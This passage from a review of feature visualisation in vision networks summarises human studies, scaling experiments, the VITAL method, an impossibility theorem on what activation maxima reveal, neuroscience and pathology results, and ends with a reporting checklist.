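In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a given channel of GoogLeNet more. As a guide, participants saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. The references were either photographs or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

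Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% of the time with photographs.

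Lucky guesses narrow the gap between these scores. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of $p$ means they know the answer in a share $2p - 1$ of trials. In the first experiment, that share is 64% with optimised images and 84% with photographs. In the second, it is 44% and 82%.

Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other people. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels picked for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This counts against the suspicion that published examples are much easier to interpret than the rest. However, the researchers took the test photographs from the extremes of each channel's responses to measure the best possible performance.

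The test images were photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that the aim is to explain how a network responds to photographs. But people can do well on this test without finding the right feature. For example, if a channel responds only to feathers, someone who matches birds with birds will usually be right.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

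*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what accompanies it. If so, optimised images should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using photographs that strongly excite a unit. They made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. For a unit that detects dog heads, that would be the copy in which the head is visible.

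Four groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. The group with no reference images chose correctly 60% of the time, and the group with optimised images 67%. The other three groups saw ordinary photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area, and all scored 66% or 67%. Reference images therefore helped a little, but optimised ones had no significant advantage over the others.

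People can beat 50% without references because units often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

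The test covered only 18 units of one network, and a square of fixed size may hide too much or too little of a feature. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the test could also have missed a small advantage for optimised images. It should still have detected the large advantage one would expect from a method that isolates causes.

### Newer and larger networks

Both studies used GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave Borowski and colleagues' test to more than 1,900 crowd workers, using randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images.

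With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People scored lower with optimised images than with photographs on all seven networks tested with both. The researchers didn't make optimised images for the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method, by Ghiasi and colleagues. It adds so much noise during the search that they considered it close to a random search for strongly activating images.

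Optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes visualisations more informative as well as prettier. For this network, photographs were still far more helpful than the optimised images.

GoogLeNet may have done well partly because the developers of the visualisation method had refined it on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit of each network, but they couldn't revisit every other choice. The optimised images therefore can't show whether newer networks are harder to interpret or just harder to visualise.

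The most discouraging result came from a slightly harder version of the test, in which the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs for two of the networks with ones from around the 99th percentile of each unit's responses. These still excite the unit more than about 99 out of 100 other photographs do. Yet scores with optimised images fell almost to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply. People had apparently learned to recognise little beyond the unit's strongest triggers.

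The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its very highest activations and to another just below them. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. The units' responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly.

### Better images and mixed sets of images

These results concern only one visualisation method, from 2017, and a later method might do better. The user study by Fel and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that MACO's images help people more than those from the older Fourier method, but it doesn't show whether they are more useful than photographs.

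Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, search for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than the usual image that maximises a response. For a class, the reference images are randomly selected photographs from that class, and for a hidden unit they are the patches of photographs that excite it most.

To compare distributions, VITAL sorts each channel's responses by size. Suppose a channel responds to the current image with strengths of 3, 1 and 2 at three positions, while its sorted responses to the photographs are 0, 4 and 8. VITAL matches the two sets by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 8, 0 and 4. The search reduces the squared differences between the responses and these targets. An image covered with copies of one motif would produce too many high responses, so the method discourages repetition without fixing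 where anything appears. DeepInversion is similar but compares only means and variances.

Matching a visualisation to photographs can bring in irrelevant content. Grass may activate many channels in pictures of birds even if the unit under study responds to beaks. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit's response. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces a response back through the network, so the result also depends on that method's accuracy.

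VITAL reports that people in user studies found its images easier to understand than those of earlier methods, and that the method also works on large vision transformers. As with EnergyDPS, though, clearer images aren't necessarily more accurate. The most informative test would compare VITAL's images with the photographs it learns from. If people predict a unit's behaviour just as well from the photographs, the synthetic images add nothing for that purpose.

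Another reply is that people should look at optimised images and photographs together, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. The mixed group in the test with covered squares did this and scored no better than the others. However, its members saw five photographs and four optimised images, while the photograph group saw nine photographs. The result shows that replacing some photographs with optimised images didn't help, but not whether adding optimised images to a full set of photographs would.

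Combining optimised images with photographs can also alert a researcher to conflicts that need further investigation, a benefit this test doesn't measure. In the earlier example, the optimised image looked like a crowd, but the photographs showed that the CLIP unit responds to repetition.

### Whether the network processes the image like a photograph

If an image optimised for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate much the same units in the layers before the output. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this on images made for the classes of GoogLeNet, because it is clear what an output unit is supposed to detect.

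For each layer, they compared all the responses to one image with all the responses to another. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put the responses in the same order of strength and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Let $r_{\text{vis}}$ be the average correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The score for a layer is

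$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the layer responds to the optimised image as it would to another photograph of the class, and 0 if it responds as it would to a photograph of something else. For example, if the correlation with photographs of the class is 0.32 for the optimised image, 0.50 for other photographs of the class and 0.30 for photographs of something else, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

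In about the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the similarity scores were close to 0. An optimised image of a cat produced activations no more like those for a photo of a cat than a photo of a pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs.

They also checked whether the optimised images scored badly just because they are unlike anything in the training data. They compared pairs of photographs showing the same kind of thing, taken from NINCO, a dataset of things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, the network processed the two photographs in a pair much more similarly than it processed an optimised image and photographs of its class. Unfamiliar content alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

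A mismatch in the earliest layers isn't necessarily a problem, because an image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects.

However, the size of the mismatch may depend on how the test treats position. The test compares responses place by place, so a cat's eye in an unusual part of the image counts as a difference. Photographs of cats vary in layout too, but they tend to show one large animal near the middle, while optimised images often scatter the animal's parts. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout. The researchers also tested only ten classes, with ten optimised images each, so the result may not hold for other networks or visualisation methods.

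Passing the test wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right. The researchers give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit doesn't respond to the cow. VITAL's images would probably also score well, because its search makes their activations resemble those for photographs. A high score would then be weak evidence that they are right, just as a high CLIPSIM is weak evidence for a picture made by inverting CLIP.

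### What a maximum can reveal in principle

Even a perfect search finds only the input with the highest response. Consider two units that each take a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, with responses

$$f(x) = x^{10} \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) = x^{0.1}.$$

The unit responses $f$ and $g$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so visualisations of the two units would be identical. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.93. The first unit is selective, because its response exceeds one half only when $x$ is above 0.93, while the second unit's response exceeds one half for almost every input.

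*Don't trust your eyes* generalises this. Suppose that for a function $f$ someone knows the inputs with the lowest and highest responses, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, and the responses themselves, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. They then predict $f(x)$ for other inputs by any rule they like. If they always choose the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, their error is at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

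The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. Whatever the rule, for every network there is another with the same minimum and maximum on which the rule's largest error is at least this big.

The proof uses a pair of functions like $f$ and $g$. One stays at its minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then rises in a straight line. The other rises first and reaches its maximum at the halfway point, where the two differ by the full range. Since both give the same visualisation, any rule must make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

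The researchers then asked whether knowing more about the function would help. The table gives the answers, where "no" means that the visualisation can't guarantee a reliable prediction.

| What one knows about the function | Can one predict $f(x)$, even roughly? | Can one tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
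| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
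| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two dumbbell networks from the section on DeepDream show why the answer is "no" even for linear functions. In one network the shape adds 12 to the score and the arm adds 3, while in the other they add 5 and 10. Both scores are lowest when neither feature is present and highest when both are, so the visualisations are the same, even though the networks give different scores to a dumbbell without an arm.

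A constraint on the search can sometimes provide the missing information. If the squares of the strengths of the shape and the arm must add up to a fixed total, the best image contains the shape and the arm in a ratio of 12 to 3 for the first network and 5 to 10 for the second. These ratios show how much weight each network gives to the arm relative to the shape. The researchers note that a penalty could make linear functions predictable, but deep networks are far from linear.

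### Whether guaranteed prediction is too strict a standard

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often training produces networks whose visualisations mislead people. The researchers point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how likely this is.

The theorem is also compatible with the human studies. People who see optimised images can predict a unit's response better than chance if the units in trained networks happen to behave as people expect, but they can't know in advance which units do.

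*Don't trust your eyes* argues that the photographs that excite a unit most also cannot guarantee correct predictions of its behaviour, because two units can share their top photographs and still respond differently to the rest. With such photographs, people still chose correctly 92% of the time. Guaranteed prediction is therefore too strict a test of a method's usefulness.

That standard is right when someone needs a guarantee, for example that a unit never responds to a person's skin colour. No collection of images that excite the unit can establish that. Someone can also build a network whose visualisations misrepresent it, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them to examine a model from a company with something to hide.

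The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the researchers tested this on 84 units that had human scores. They started a search from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at each step. People did better on units whose gradient turned less during the first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the researchers found no relationship with how far the whole search strayed from a straight line (0.02), and they call the evidence preliminary.

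### Exciting neurons in the visual cortex

Some of the better evidence that synthesised images capture something real comes from neuroscience. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a deep network as a model of V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex. They used the model to synthesise images predicted to excite the neurons at particular recording sites, then showed the images to monkeys. These images could make the neurons fire more than natural images normally do.

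An adversarial pattern that exploits the quirks of one artificial network would be unlikely to do this, so the images must have contained features that the model and the neurons share. The experiment also sets a demanding standard, because the researchers had to predict the responses of a separate system instead of measuring the activation they had optimised.

However, this result, like the activation of a unit, is about very strong responses. It supports the claim that a synthesised image shows something that excites a neuron, but it doesn't show that people could work out from the image how the neuron responds to an ordinary scene, which is what the human studies tested.

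### Class visualisations in pathology

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) is a useful case because experts judged its images. The researchers trained a classifier on top of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, and maximised the classifier's logits to make images for nine types of bowel tissue and eleven types of cancer. Four pathologists independently labelled these images and real ones.

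The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is how often two pathologists chose the same label, averaged over all pairs and images, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. For the nine types of tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on the synthetic ones. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, this means that two of them agreed on about 78% of the real images and 39% of the synthetic ones.

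Some synthetic images were easy to recognise. Those for fat showed large empty bubbles with thin walls, and those for lymphocytes showed densely packed small nuclei. Connective tissue and muscle were harder to tell apart, but the real tissues also look alike under a microscope. For the eleven types of cancer, the pathologists hardly agreed on the synthetic images.

Their agreement on real images was also lower for cancers, so some of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Small patches of tissue may not contain enough information for a person to identify the organ a tumour came from. But the classifier identified the type of cancer correctly for 86% of patches. Either it uses patterns that pathologists don't normally rely on, or the synthetic images fail to convey the patterns it uses. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

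The researchers also made activation atlases, which map what a layer represents. They arranged the activations for thousands of real patches on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and searched for an image whose activations matched the average. Kappa was 0.58 for the tissue atlas. For cancers, it ranged from 0.82 with a few broad groups to 0.11 with all eleven types. The atlas images produced more agreement on tissue than the class images did, perhaps because averages of real activations are closer to an ordinary patch's activations than maximised ones are.

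Agreement between pathologists shows that a synthetic image contains something experts recognise, but not that the image helps them predict the classifier's scores. One could test this by showing pathologists two real patches and asking which one the classifier scores higher for muscle. Before the test, one group would see the synthetic images, another would see the real patches with the highest scores, and a third would see no images.

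The researchers didn't run the processing test either, although they had most of what it requires. They compared synthetic and real images using activations from several layers of UNI, but only to see whether this could assign labels in place of the pathologists. With a baseline for pairs of real patches, the same measurements could show where in the network the synthetic images stop resembling real tissue.

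The images also come from a single trained classifier, although the researchers trained five to estimate its accuracy. Images from all five would show which features appear consistently. The researchers call the images exploratory summaries of learned patterns and say that agreement between experts doesn't show that the images accurately reflect how the classifier makes its decisions.

### A checklist for reporting a visualisation

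- Name the network, its training data, and the exact target, including whether a class target is a logit or a probability.
- List every constraint, the starting image and the number of steps. Say whether someone chose any of these because the results looked better.
- Disclose any photographs, stored statistics or generative model that influenced the image, and show what they produce without the network under study.
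- Say how you selected the units. If you picked them by hand, add a random sample.
- Show several results from different starting points, including failures.
- Give the activation that the image reaches, next to the highest and the typical activation for real photographs.
- Show the photographs that excite the unit most, along with some that excite it only moderately.
- Report the similarity to photographs layer by layer, with baselines for pairs from the same class and from different classes.
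- If you claim that the image helps people understand the network, test whether they can predict its responses, and include one group that sees photographs and one that sees nothing.
- If you claim that the network relies on a feature, add or remove that feature in real photographs and measure the change.
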